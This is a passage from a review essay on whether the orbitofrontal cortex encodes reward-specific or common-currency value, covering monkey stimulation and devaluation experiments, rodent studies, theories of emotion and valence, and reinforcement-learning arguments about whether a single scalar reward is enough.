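| 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1A = 3B |
| 0 to 6 | 0 to 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1A = 2.4B |

The current should therefore favour the juice with the wider range. About three quarters of offer value neurons fire more as value rises. The prediction depends on this majority, because extra spikes in the other neurons would signal less value.

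The experimenters tested the prediction in 97 sessions with two monkeys. They passed 50 microamperes through the OFC during the one second that both offers were on the screen. Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, and the shift tended to be larger when the ranges differed more. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when they expect a more valuable drink.

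The bias toward the juice with the wider range was at least as strong in 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. This suggests that the monkeys were not merely confused and falling back on the juice they chose more in that session, which was often the one with the wider range. In 33 cases the experimenters also ran two consecutive sessions with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias usually changed with the ranges.

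Ballesta and colleagues argue that only offer value neurons could produce this bias. Chosen juice neurons do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value neurons adapt to a single range covering both juices, so extra spikes in either group would not favour the juice with the wider range.

The same reasoning counts against the idea that the choice was based on general values for the left and right offers. The juices changed sides from trial to trial, so neurons for the left and right offers would have adapted to the same range, and a current would have added the same value to each. The bias depended on the range of each juice, so the current probably altered signals tied to particular juices. This is strong causal evidence that reward-specific values feed into a choice, at least between two drinks. The brain may still convert them into a general value at a later stage.

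### Disrupting the comparison

In another experiment in the same study, the experimenters presented the two offers one after the other and used stronger currents, usually 125 microamperes. Stimulation during either offer made the monkeys favour the other one. One explanation is that a strong current replaces the natural signals of some neurons. Suppose offers of juices A and B are both worth 3, and the current replaces the signals of a fifth of the offer value neurons while A is on the screen. The remaining neurons signal only 2.4 for A. The signals produced by the current add equally to both juices and cancel out, so the monkey prefers B.

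The strong current also made choices noisier, but only when applied during the second offer. The monkey could not compare the offers until it had seen both, which suggests that the current disrupted the comparison. But a current this strong can also affect nerve fibres that run beneath the OFC to other areas.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamperes, a current too weak to spread far. Across 91 sessions with two monkeys, the current did not systematically change the exchange rate between the juices, and it produced at most a marginal preference for one position in the sequence. But choices again became noisier when the current came during the second offer, but not during the first. If the current had only made the representation of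 the on-screen offer's value less precise, it should have made choices noisier at either time.

The monkeys did not make more errors or respond more slowly, so they had not lost interest in the task. They also did not default to choosing one side or repeating their last choice.

| Current (microamperes) | Favours the juice with the wider range | Favours the offer shown without current | Makes choices noisier |
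|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | No | No | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 | Weakly | No | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

Oddly, the noise disappears at 25 and 50 microamperes and returns at higher currents. Ballesta and colleagues speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which have a lower threshold, and so upset the balance between excitation and inhibition that a comparison circuit needs. Moderate currents would excite both inhibitory and excitatory neurons and preserve the balance. To test this, experimenters would have to measure which cells each current excites.

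### Where the comparison takes place

The 2022 result is a problem for Rolls's view that the OFC represents values and the vmPFC compares them. Rolls could reply that the vmPFC needs a steady signal from the OFC during the comparison, and that the current corrupted this signal. But the monkey also had to evaluate the first offer, so Rolls would need to explain why the same interference did no harm during that offer. Perhaps the vmPFC uses both values only once the second offer appears, and the current interferes with recalling the first.

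Rolls has a better reply in his work with Grabenhorst, which suggested that the same kind of circuit could represent value and make choices. Competition might then begin in the OFC and finish in the vmPFC. Ballesta and colleagues do not rule out a contribution from other areas. Stimulating the vmPFC with equally weak currents in the same task would test the idea. Rolls would have to give up a clean division between the two regions, but he could still claim that values stay specific to each reward until they compete.

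The value-difference neurons that Setogawa and colleagues found in area 13 are further evidence for a comparison in the OFC. Their monkeys chose between amounts of water that required different amounts of work. The experimenters calculated the value of each option as R / e^(kD), where R is the number of drops, D the number of short tasks the monkey had to complete, and k how steeply work reduced value. With one monkey's average k of 0.46, four drops for four tasks were worth 0.64, almost the same as one drop for one task (0.63).

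When the second option appeared, 56 of 256 neurons tracked the difference between the two values and 17 tracked the value of the option the monkey would choose. By the time the monkey responded, 12 tracked the difference and 53 tracked the value of the chosen option. If the OFC compares the options and then represents the result, the signals should appear in this order, although the difference signal could also reach the OFC from a comparison made elsewhere.

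The experimenters then silenced the area on both sides of the brain with muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Both monkeys took the worse option more often, but only when the two values were close. Rolls can easily explain this, since imprecise values would also cause mistakes mainly in close choices. The reward was always water, so the experiment did not test whether the difference signal would be the same for two unlike rewards.

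### Choosing after a meal of one food

Devaluation experiments test more directly whether the OFC is involved in valuing particular rewards. Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015, *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*) taught five macaques to pick the rewarded picture in each of 60 pairs. Half the rewarded pictures earned one food, such as peanuts, and half earned another, such as M&Ms. The monkeys then chose between pictures that earned different foods, before and after eating their fill of one.

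The score was the drop in choices of the eaten food after the meal, as a share of the choices of that food before the meal. Suppose a monkey picks peanut pictures 16 times out of 30 before a meal of peanuts and 6 times afterwards. In another week, it picks M&M pictures 14 times before a meal of M&Ms and 5 times afterwards. The score over both weeks is (10 + 9) / (16 + 14) = 0.63.

The experimenters used a drug similar to muscimol to silence either area 13 or area 11, which lies about 5 mm further forward. When they silenced area 13 before the meal, the monkeys shifted their choices much less, but when they silenced it after the meal, the monkeys chose normally. Silencing area 11 had the opposite effects. Area 13 seems to register the food's new value during the meal, and area 11 seems to help apply that value when the monkey chooses between pictures.

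This account does not easily explain why injecting the drug into area 11 before the meal had no effect, since the drug lasts for hours and should still have been active during the choices. Murray and colleagues suggest that other prefrontal areas compensated. In a similar experiment in 2011, West and colleagues found that silencing the OFC either before or after the meal disrupted choices. They injected muscimol midway between the two areas, so they probably silenced both.

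In Rolls's model of satiety, the synapses that carry a food's taste to OFC neurons weaken during the meal. The monkeys still avoided the eaten food when neurons in area 13 were silenced after the meal, so by then information about satiety must also have been available somewhere other than the synapses onto those neurons.

Murray and colleagues cite lesion evidence that monkeys need areas 11 and 13 to adjust to devaluation, but not area 14, on the inner side of the OFC. In *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, lesions of the OFC impaired this adjustment, but lesions of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex did not. In Stoll and Rudebeck's recordings, however, a ventrolateral area was the only one where single neurons combined several attributes of an option. Monkeys can apparently lose much of the ventrolateral region and still adjust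 their choices to what they have just eaten.

### What the monkeys could still do

The monkeys with OFC lesions were at least as fast as the others at learning which objects brought food, and they ate similar amounts during the meal. Murray's monkeys still solved the familiar picture pairs with area 11 silenced, and with either area silenced they kept their usual preferences if they had not just eaten. When they could see the two foods, they reliably avoided the one they had filled up on. They knew which pictures brought food but failed to connect that knowledge with their satiety.

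An animal that stored only a general value for each picture would behave this way. Suppose it has learned a value of 5 for a peanut picture and 4 for an M&M picture. Neither value identifies the food, so after a meal of peanuts the animal cannot tell which values to lower and keeps choosing the peanut picture. To choose correctly, it has to know which food each picture predicts and what that food is worth now.

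*Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* supports this interpretation. Monkeys that had lost these areas soon after birth kept choosing objects that brought the food they had just eaten, and the problem was more pronounced when they were retested at a later age. Yet they adapted normally when the experimenters swapped which of two objects brought food. After a swap, a monkey can correct an object's stored value by picking the object and getting nothing, whereas after a meal it has to work out the object's new value before trying it.

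The OFC therefore seems to contribute something specific to each reward, as Rolls argues. A common-currency theory also needs this contribution, because the brain has to identify the coming food before it can compute an up-to-date general value. The results count against the view that the OFC holds only general values, but not against Sripada's view, which allows specific values to come first. Choices between visible foods remain normal, which shows that satiety also changes the value of food somewhere outside the OFC.

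The human OFC seems to play a similar role. In 2020, James Howard and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the side of the head to disrupt the network that includes the OFC, which lies too deep to reach directly. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes such an experiment, in which pictures predicted the odours of sweet and savoury foods. After the pulses, people kept choosing pictures that predicted the odour of the food they had just eaten, although they rated the odours no differently from other participants. Like the monkeys, they could judge the reward but did not use that judgement to choose between pictures. The pulses reached the OFC through the lateral prefrontal cortex, so disruption there may also have contributed.

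### Conflicting results in rats and mice

Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results about whether the OFC is necessary for ordinary choices between rewards. In 2017, Matthew Gardner and colleagues trained rats to choose between different kinds and numbers of food pellets by touching symbols on two screens. Silencing the lateral OFC with light did not change the rats' preferences or make their choices noisier or less transitive. It did prevent the rats from responding normally to devaluation in a separate task.

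Kuwabara and colleagues found the opposite in mice choosing between water and sugar water. When light was used to silence the lateral OFC, the exchange rate between the drinks varied erratically from session to session and choices became noisier. The mice also relied more on habits such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. The light had no such effect on three mice without the light-sensitive protein.

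Kuwabara and his co-authors suspect that the rats' OFC was never fully silent. The experimenters had made the neurons sensitive to light with a virus, which takes time to work, and they ran the choice task before the devaluation task. They also used a less effective method of silencing.

The timing cannot easily explain a later experiment, which Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) describe in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*. The rats again chose between pellets, but sometimes ate one kind beforehand. Silencing the OFC disrupted the effect of this meal on their choices but left their established preferences intact, so the method worked well enough to change behaviour in the choice task. In another experiment, silencing the OFC impaired choices between two familiar kinds of pellet when they first appeared as a pair, but not once the rats had chosen between them.

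Rats may therefore need the OFC to work out a preference but not to repeat one. This would fit Hayden and Niv's view that animals often rely on learned tendencies. It does not explain why the mice still needed the OFC after at least five days of practice with the full task.

### Value or prediction

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main function of the OFC is to represent how a task or environment is organised, including what leads to what. An animal can use this knowledge to predict an outcome and derive its value, but it can also derive other things from it.

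Their best evidence comes from learning without reward. An animal first experiences two neutral cues together, such as a tone followed by a light. It then learns that the light predicts food, and afterwards it also responds to the tone, although the tone was never followed by food. Rats whose OFC was silenced during the first stage later failed to infer that the tone predicted food. That stage involved no reward, so the OFC could not have been contributing a value.

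This account explains the devaluation results well, because the monkeys had to predict a particular food from a picture. It is also consistent with Rolls's view that the OFC keeps track of which reward is coming. It explains the range-dependent bias less well, because extra spikes in the monkey OFC acted like extra value. Zhou and colleagues note that artificially exciting an area does not show that a choice depends on it, but Setogawa's monkeys, trained on the tasks for about a year, chose worse when part of the OFC was silenced. The OFC may well support both prediction and valuation, and experiments that vary only value or only task structure will tend to find whichever one they vary.

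Much of the case for prediction rests on studies of rats, which Rolls largely sets aside. He has long argued that the OFC is "poorly developed in rodents", and Rolls (2009) adds that the macaque OFC resembles the human one in its layout, cell structure and probably its connections. Kuwabara and colleagues answer that the lateral OFC of rodents corresponds to areas 11 and 13 in monkeys, because damage to either has similar effects after devaluation and because their mice had types of value neuron similar to those in monkeys. *Foraging with the frontal cortex*, a cross-species review, also reports that rats and macaques behave alike in devaluation tasks.

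The match is imperfect even there. In the pellet task, rats chose the preferred pellet more often after a meal of it, whereas monkeys chose a food less often after eating their fill of it. *The drive to strive* also points out that early devaluation research concerned links between actions and outcomes, while the monkey experiments tested links between objects and outcomes. Rats generally need the OFC to adjust to devaluation when a cue predicts the food, but often don't need it when they have learned an action that produces the food.

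Rolls's anatomical argument is therefore a good reason not to settle how monkeys compare juices by studying mice, whose neurons represented offers by side instead of by juice. It is a weaker reason to ignore the rodent evidence on devaluation, because cue-based experiments in rats, macaques and people give similar results. The argument also doesn't rule out the prediction account. Zhou and colleagues cite human scans in which researchers could tell from OFC activity which of 16 stages of a task a person had reached, including stages that nothing on the screen identified. Those scans are only correlational evidence, and silencing the macaque OFC while the animal learns that one neutral picture follows another would be a better test.

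## Whether emotion needs reward-specific value

Damage to the OFC affects emotion as well as choice. Rolls cites patients who, after such damage, had weaker emotions and trouble recognising emotion in faces and voices. He holds that emotion depends on the values the OFC represents. Separate values for separate rewards could then explain why the pleasure of a sweet taste differs from that of a caress. But a general sense of good or bad, combined with knowledge of what it is about, might explain the difference equally well.

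### Rolls's theory of emotion

Rolls defines emotions as states that occur when a reward or punisher arrives, fails to arrive or stops, and that have particular functions. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid.

*A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* (Rolls, 2013) describes two of these functions. Emotions prepare the body for action, for instance by changing the heart rate and releasing adrenaline. They also provide goals that can be pursued through different actions, as with the rat that could raise or lower its tail for food.

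In 2025 Rolls distinguished motivation, the state before an outcome, from emotion, the state after it. If an animal has a 50 per cent chance of juice worth 1 unit, its motivational state has a value of 0.5 while it waits, and its emotional state has a value of 1 or 0 once it knows the result. Learned signals also count as outcomes, so someone can fear an approaching bus that has not hit anyone.

Rolls names six things that make one emotion differ from another.

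| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the reward or punisher arrives, fails to arrive or stops | Happiness at winning money, frustration at not winning it, relief when a pain stops |
| Intensity | Losing a coin or losing a house |
| How many associations one thing has | Conflict or guilt over something that brings both reward and punishment |
| The primary reinforcer | A sweet taste or a pleasant touch |
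| The learned reinforcer | The same touch on the arm from two different people |
| Whether the individual can act | Anger at a loss that one can do something about, sadness at one that one cannot |

Rolls estimates that there are about 100 primary reinforcers, many of them unrelated to food and drink. He lists a smile, a threatening face, a warning call, an infant's crying, acceptance by a group, play and solving an intellectual problem, though he allows that some items on the list may turn out to be learned.

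He groups the possible events under four headings: a reward arrives, a punisher arrives, a reward fails to arrive or stops, and a punisher fails to arrive or stops. If each of 100 reinforcers is either a reward or a punisher, two headings apply to each, which gives 200 types of emotion before intensity is considered. Applying all four headings to each would give 400, which is too high because a sweet taste, for example, is not normally a punisher as well as a reward. A brain that represented only how good or bad something was, and whether it arrived, would have four types. The counts of 200 and 400 both rest on a rough estimate of the number of reinforcers, and nobody has shown that every combination produces a distinct emotion.

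### From different feelings to separate values

Rolls observes that not receiving ice cream is very different emotionally from not receiving a pleasant touch. An argument from this observation to reward-specific value needs three premises:

1. Two emotions can differ in kind even when they are equally intense and both follow the loss of a reward.
2. They differ because the missing rewards differ.
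3. The kind of reward can affect the emotion only if the brain has a separate value signal for each reward.

Rolls asserts the first two claims. The third moves from emotion to how the brain represents value, and he gives no separate argument for it.

His choice of missing rewards is a good one. Eating ice cream and feeling a caress are different sensations, so they would feel different even if they were equally pleasant. When either fails to arrive, there is no taste or touch to distinguish one disappointment from the other. But the disappointed person still knows what was missing and may imagine it. The brain could represent the disappointment with a general signal for "bad" and use this knowledge to represent what the disappointment is about.

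The next table compares the two arrangements, with ice cream and touch each worth 6 units.

| Event | Separate values (ice cream, touch) | General valence and its object |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream arrives | +6, 0 | +6, ice cream |
| Ice cream fails to arrive | −6, 0 | −6, ice cream |
| Touch fails to arrive | 0, −6 | −6, touch |
| Touch arrives, ice cream does not | −6, +6 | 0, ice cream and touch |

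Both arrangements distinguish the first three events, so the third premise is false as stated. The last row is a problem for a single valence because its total of 0 is the same as if nothing had happened, whereas a person might be pleased about the touch and disappointed about the ice cream. The brain could represent both reactions by attaching a valence to each object, −6 for the ice cream and +6 for the touch. It would then have separate values on a common scale, as Rolls proposes, and the two accounts would differ only in whether the same neurons signal both values.

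Rolls's list also weakens the third premise. The same touch, and so the same primary reinforcer, can produce different emotions when it comes from different people, so the difference must come from the representation of the person. The same loss can lead to anger or sadness, depending on what the individual can do about it. If knowledge of people and possible actions can differentiate emotions, knowledge of the missing reward should be able to do so too.

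The brain has representations of objects that this alternative could use. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* proposes that the insula combines taste and smell into a flavour before the OFC works out its value. A theory that combines valence with an object must also let the object influence the valence, because information about the object can change its value. In an experiment that Rolls describes, people smelled the same cheesy odour labelled "cheddar cheese" on some trials and "body odor" on others. They found it more pleasant when it was labelled as cheese, and activity in the medial OFC changed accordingly.

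Recordings from macaques count against the simplest version of a general valence. Some OFC neurons fire when an expected reward fails to arrive but do not respond to a signal for unpleasant salt water, while other neurons respond to signals for punishers. A missing reward and a signal for salt water are both bad for the monkey, so the OFC distinguishes at least two kinds of bad event. To support the ice cream example, experimenters would also need to find neurons that respond when one reward is missing but not when another that the monkey values equally is missing.

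### Pleasure and core affect

In *Pleasure: the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Michel Cabanac started from McFarland and Sibly's point that an animal must compare its needs on a common scale, and proposed that this scale is pleasure. Someone who is cold and hungry would weigh the pleasure of warmth against the pleasure of food and choose whatever brought the most pleasure overall. In later work he described every sensation as having a quality, an intensity, a duration and a degree of pleasantness, so warmth and food can feel different in quality and still be compared by how pleasant they are.

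The psychologist James Russell describes feelings by valence and arousal, and calls the combination core affect. Excitement and calm are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so core affect alone does not distinguish them. In Russell's account, core affect is only one part of an episode of fear or anger, which also includes what the person takes to be its cause, how they judge the situation and what they do.

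Core affect can also occur without an object, as when someone wakes up miserable for no reason. This is easier to explain with a general valence than with a separate value for each reward, because a low mood need not be about the lack of any particular reward. Rolls accepts that moods can occur without an external cause, as in some types of depression. He could say that many reward systems have become less responsive at once, but he would then need to explain what affects them all.

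The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions from core affect and context. In her theory, core affect reflects the state of the body, and people interpret it using learned concepts. The same unpleasant agitation might become fear before an exam and anger in a traffic jam.

Rolls objects that Barrett gives no systematic account of which emotion will arise when, whereas he gives one based on six factors. This is an advantage, since a theory that relies on context needs to specify which features of the context matter. Rolls also doubts that valence and arousal are the basic dimensions of emotion. Researchers often find such dimensions by looking for the few that account for most of the variation in people's answers to questionnaires, and he sees no reason why these should provide a principled classification. He treats arousal as a result of the intensity of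 a reward or punisher.

His other objection to Barrett is that emotion does not require feedback from the body. People with spinal cord injuries still feel emotions, and patients whose autonomic nerves had degenerated did as well as other people in a gambling task that tests emotional decisions. These findings are evidence against theories that require bodily feedback, but not against a general valence, which the brain could compute without it.

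Rolls also cites an experiment in which people received injections of adrenaline or a related hormone and then met an actor who either provoked them or played happily with a hula hoop. The hormone could change how strong their emotion was, but the situation determined which emotion they felt. Rolls concludes that the brain's assessment of rewards and punishers determines the emotion. Russell and Barrett could equally take it as an example of general arousal that gets its character from the situation. (Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results.)

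The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that valence is a representation of value, so when freshly baked bread smells pleasant, the pleasantness represents the bread as good. The brain can then compare how good different things seem. If he is right, researchers who look for a shared code for pleasantness are also looking for a common currency.

### Scans of pleasant and unpleasant experiences

In 2014, Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues tested whether pictures and tastes share a code for valence (*Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*). Sixteen people looked at 128 pictures ranging from very pleasant to very unpleasant, then took 100 sips of sweet, sour, salty, bitter or tasteless liquid. The experimenters had matched the four tastes for intensity, so that a difference in strength could not be mistaken for a difference in pleasantness. Participants rated how positive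 and how negative they found each picture and sip.

The researchers then compared every picture with every sip, making 12,800 pairs. If a region uses the same valence code for both senses, a pleasant picture and a pleasant sip should produce more similar patterns of activity than a pleasant picture and an unpleasant sip. Activity in the OFC fit this prediction. Patterns in the ventral temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects by sight, varied with the valence of both pictures and tastes, but with a different code for each.

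In the medial OFC and vmPFC, fine-grained patterns of activity put pleasant and unpleasant pictures at opposite ends of a scale. Average activity rose as pictures became either more pleasant or more unpleasant, so on its own it would have misleadingly suggested that the region registered only how strongly people felt.

The participants' two ratings had an average correlation of −0.53. If positive and negative feelings were exact opposites on one scale, the correlation would have been −1. Imprecise ratings probably explain some of the gap, but the rest could reflect mixed feelings that a single valence cannot represent.

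This experiment suits Rolls's question better than bids for snacks do, because a sweet or bitter liquid in the mouth is a primary reinforcer. It is good evidence for a shared pattern but, like other scanning studies, not for shared neurons. The code was only weakly consistent across people. When Chikazoe and colleagues used other participants' OFC patterns to identify how someone felt about a picture, they were right 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was about 54 per cent between pictures and tastes.

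*Representations of modality specific affective processing* (2014) reports the opposite result for pictures and sounds. Brain activity distinguished good from bad within each sense, but the codes did not carry over from one sense to the other. Valence was incidental to the task in that experiment, whereas Chikazoe's participants rated every picture and sip on the same scales. A shared code may therefore appear mainly when people have to evaluate things, a concern that also applied to the bidding experiment.

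In another experiment, fifty-five people felt painful heat and painful pressure, heard unpleasant sounds and saw unpleasant pictures, each at four levels of intensity. After each experience, they rated how much they wanted to avoid it in future. The researchers fitted five patterns of brain activity to these ratings, one for all four kinds of experience together and one for each kind separately.

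The general pattern predicted the ratings for every kind, with correlations from 0.31 for sounds to 0.66 for heat. Each specific pattern predicted the ratings for its own kind, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.64, and mostly failed with the others. Adding the specific pattern to the general one improved the predictions, so the general pattern missed some brain activity that varied with unpleasantness. The general pattern did not respond to pleasant pictures, so it probably did not merely track arousal. It failed in a later group who heard crying and gunshots, so it does not cover every unpleasant experience.

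The specific patterns fit Rolls's theory, but most of them were not where it would place them. The pattern for unpleasant sounds was mainly in the auditory cortex, and the one for unpleasant pictures was mainly in the visual cortex, though it extended to the amygdala and part of the OFC. Rolls holds that the sensory areas represent what a stimulus is before the OFC represents its value. The heat, pressure and sounds that people most wanted to avoid were also the most intense, so the sensory areas may have been responding to intensity. In that case the results would fit a general representation of unpleasantness combined with a sensory representation of its source.

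Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained a decoder on the brain activity of 121 people as they looked at unpleasant pictures. It could tell strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5 per cent accuracy, but it did not respond to physical pain. If all unpleasant states produced the same pattern, it should have responded to both. The result is therefore evidence that the two states differ, but only weakly suggests that they have no general component in common. A decoder trained only on pictures can use any brain activity that accompanies an upsetting picture, including parts of the response that pain does not share.

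Recent work on smell raises doubts about whether pleasant and unpleasant experiences share a scale. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, analysed scans of three people who each spent 18 hours in the scanner and smelled 160 odours. They trained a decoder to predict how unpleasant the bad odours were and tested it on the good ones, then did the reverse.

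Suppose a pattern's activity rises from 2 to 8 as an odour's rating falls from −2 to −8. The decoder learns to predict the rating by reversing the sign of the activity. If the pattern tracks valence, its activity for a very pleasant odour should be −8 (well below baseline), and the decoder will correctly predict +8. If the pattern tracks how extreme an odour is, its activity for a very pleasant odour will be 8, so the decoder will predict −8 and rank the pleasant odours in reverse order.

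In the amygdala and the primary olfactory cortex, the decoder performed at chance, which suggests separate codes for pleasant and unpleasant odours. In the OFC it tended to rank the odours in reverse, as expected if the OFC encodes how extreme an odour is (its salience). The effect was small. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was −0.07, compared with about 0.2 when the decoder was trained and tested only on pleasant or only on unpleasant odours.

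Sagar and colleagues also compared patterns across the whole range of pleasantness, much as Chikazoe and colleagues had done, and this time they did find valence in the OFC. They point out that such an analysis can detect valence from a simple difference between good and bad odours, even without a continuous scale that runs through both. Chikazoe's shared valence code may partly reflect such a difference. The new result comes from only three people, but it fits Rolls's view that rewards mainly activate the medial OFC and punishers the lateral OFC. The study did not test whether two kinds of pleasant experience have separate codes.

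Pictures and smells are also much simpler than most of what people feel emotional about. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching*, from 2025, suggests that valence may depend on context, so that enjoying Sherlock's banter with Watson may feel different, and look different in the brain, from enjoying a football team's victory in *Friday Night Lights*. This might explain why valence is hard to predict across films from the connections between brain regions. Another possible explanation is that valence shows up in patterns of activity and not in connections.

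### Why habits might lack emotion

In 2025 Rolls narrowed his definition of emotion. He now holds that a reward or punisher produces an emotion when its current value controls what the individual does, and that emotion fades when the behaviour becomes a habit. For example, a cook who has just been burned may feel some fear when reaching for a hot pan, but years later picks up a cloth first out of habit, without feeling anything.

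Devaluing a food can distinguish responses made for a goal from those triggered directly by a signal. After long training, an animal may keep responding to the signal for a food it no longer wants. Rolls argues that the signal now triggers the response directly, without needing an emotional state in between. He excludes classically conditioned responses from emotion for the same reason. A bell can make a dog salivate without giving it a goal, and people with amygdala damage can lose some conditioned responses while their feelings hardly change.

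His evidence that habits lack emotion is weak. He notes that people perform them with few bodily signs of emotion, such as a raised heart rate. But in the same article he warns against inferring feelings from bodily responses, because brain damage can affect one and spare the other. By that reasoning, a normal heart rate doesn't reliably show that a feeling is absent. Asking people how they feel as an action turns into a habit would be a more direct test.

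The restriction is also hard to reconcile with sadness. Rolls says that people feel sad when they have lost something and can do nothing about it, but then the lost reward is not guiding any action. He could reply that an emotion is a state that can guide action, even when no action is available. On that reading, a habit can still lead to an emotion when it fails. Someone who presses the button on a coffee machine every morning without thinking may well be angry when no coffee comes out.

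If Rolls is right about habits, emotion requires information about particular rewards. To act for a goal, an animal must combine what the goal is with what it is worth now, which the monkeys with OFC lesions failed to do. But the animal does not need a separate value signal for each reward. A monkey that represents "peanuts, now worth 1" has the information it needs, even if the same neurons would represent a value of 1 for M&Ms.

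### What makes an emotion felt

In Rolls's theory, a state counts as an emotion because of how it arises and what it does, and the kind of reward helps to determine which emotion it is. A difference between two states does not make either of them an emotion, or make anyone feel it. Rolls allows that states that guide action towards a goal may not be conscious.

Rolls explains conscious feelings with a separate hypothesis about reasoning. When a plan with several steps fails, a person has to work out which step was wrong, and this requires thinking about earlier thoughts. He proposes that it feels like something to have these higher-order thoughts, and that an emotion becomes conscious when this reasoning system processes it. He points to connections from the lateral OFC to language areas, including some in and near Broca's area, which is important for speech and grammar. The amygdala has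 far fewer of these connections, which would explain why damage to it has little effect on feelings. The connections support the hypothesis only indirectly, since they show only that the OFC can influence what people report about their feelings.

The hypothesis weakens the ice cream example as evidence about value. People know by reflecting on them that missing ice cream and missing a touch feel different. If feelings arise in a reasoning system, that system can also use memory, language and the senses to identify what is missing. The two disappointments could then feel different even if the OFC sent the system the same value signal for both.

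## Whether one reward number is enough to learn from

People are disappointed by missing ice cream only if they have learned to expect it. In reinforcement learning, the feedback for learning such expectations is usually a single number, which doesn't show whether the reward was food, warmth or company. This raises two questions. The first is whether one number can express every goal that an animal or a machine might have. The second is whether a learner that receives only one reward number must also represent only one. Even if the answer to the first is yes, the second remains open, because learners usually observe much more than their reward.

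### Reward, value and prediction error

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, such as an animal or a program, that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. At each step it receives a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually counting later rewards for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10%, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 now. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent expects from then on, discounted in this way.

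Agents can learn values from their errors. Suppose an agent expects 4 from pressing a lever and gets 6, with nothing to follow. Its prediction error is +2, and if it corrects a tenth of each error, it raises its estimate to 4.2. When rewards may come several steps later, the agent uses its own estimate for the next situation as a stand-in for them:

prediction error = reward now + discounted value of the next situation − value expected

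Computer scientists call this temporal-difference learning. Every term in the formula is an amount of reward, regardless of kind, so an agent that learns only this way never learns which kind to expect.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward number. Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, separately claim that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence. For example, a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, a program whose reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences in Go with no other goal.

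Silver and colleagues suggested that one reward number (a scalar) could represent a weighted combination of aims. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that animals and machines usually have several aims, and that a list of rewards (a vector) serves them better than one number. They object that some good compromises don't come out best under any weighting.

Suppose a monkey must settle near one of three trees for a season. The first provides 10 units of food and no water, the second 10 units of water and no food, and the third 4 units of each. The monkey needs both, so it should choose the third. But if it scores each tree by a weighted sum of food and water, with weights that add up to 1, the third tree always scores 4 and one of the others always scores at least 5.

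An engineer could avoid this problem by rewarding the smaller of the two amounts, which is still a single number. That works for a single choice between trees but fails if the monkey eats and drinks at different times, because the smaller amount is then zero at every step. The reward for a drink would have to depend on how much the monkey has already eaten and drunk.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet has produced animals with separate rewards for eating, drinking and company. They accept that the vmPFC may represent something like a common currency, but point out that its exchange rates change with hunger and thirst. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that animals have many drives but think this alone does not refute the reward hypothesis. If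 hunger counts as part of the animal's situation, a single reward number can be high for food when the animal is hungry and low when it is full.

### The conditions for a single number

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that one reward number per step, based only on the latest experience, can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules for consistent choices among gambles. The fifth is that putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by some factor but may not reverse the preference.

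Reward-specific satiety can violate the fifth condition. Suppose a monkey eats fruit or nuts at a morning meal and an evening meal, and prefers not to eat the same food twice. If it eats fruit in the morning, it prefers nuts in the evening. Switching the morning meal to nuts reverses that preference.

No reward that depends only on the current food and the time of day can express this goal. Fruit in the morning, nuts in the morning, fruit in the evening and nuts in the evening each occur once across the two varied plans and once across the two monotonous ones. Whatever the four rewards are, the two pairs of plans therefore earn the same total, so the varied plans cannot both earn more than the monotonous ones. This example has the same structure as one that David Abel and colleagues used in 2021. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the earlier work proved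 that for any finite environment there is some division of behaviours into good and bad that no such reward can express.

The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on what the monkey last ate, for instance 1 for a different food and 0 for the same one. The reward is still a single number, but something has to record which food the monkey has had enough of, and in Rolls's theory reward-specific satiety does this.

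### Limits and priorities

Goals with a limit cause a different problem. For example, an animal might want as much food as possible while keeping its average daily risk at or below 2 units.

| Where the animal spends the day | Food | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 4 |
| Forest edge | 4 | 1 |
| Nest | 0 | 0 |

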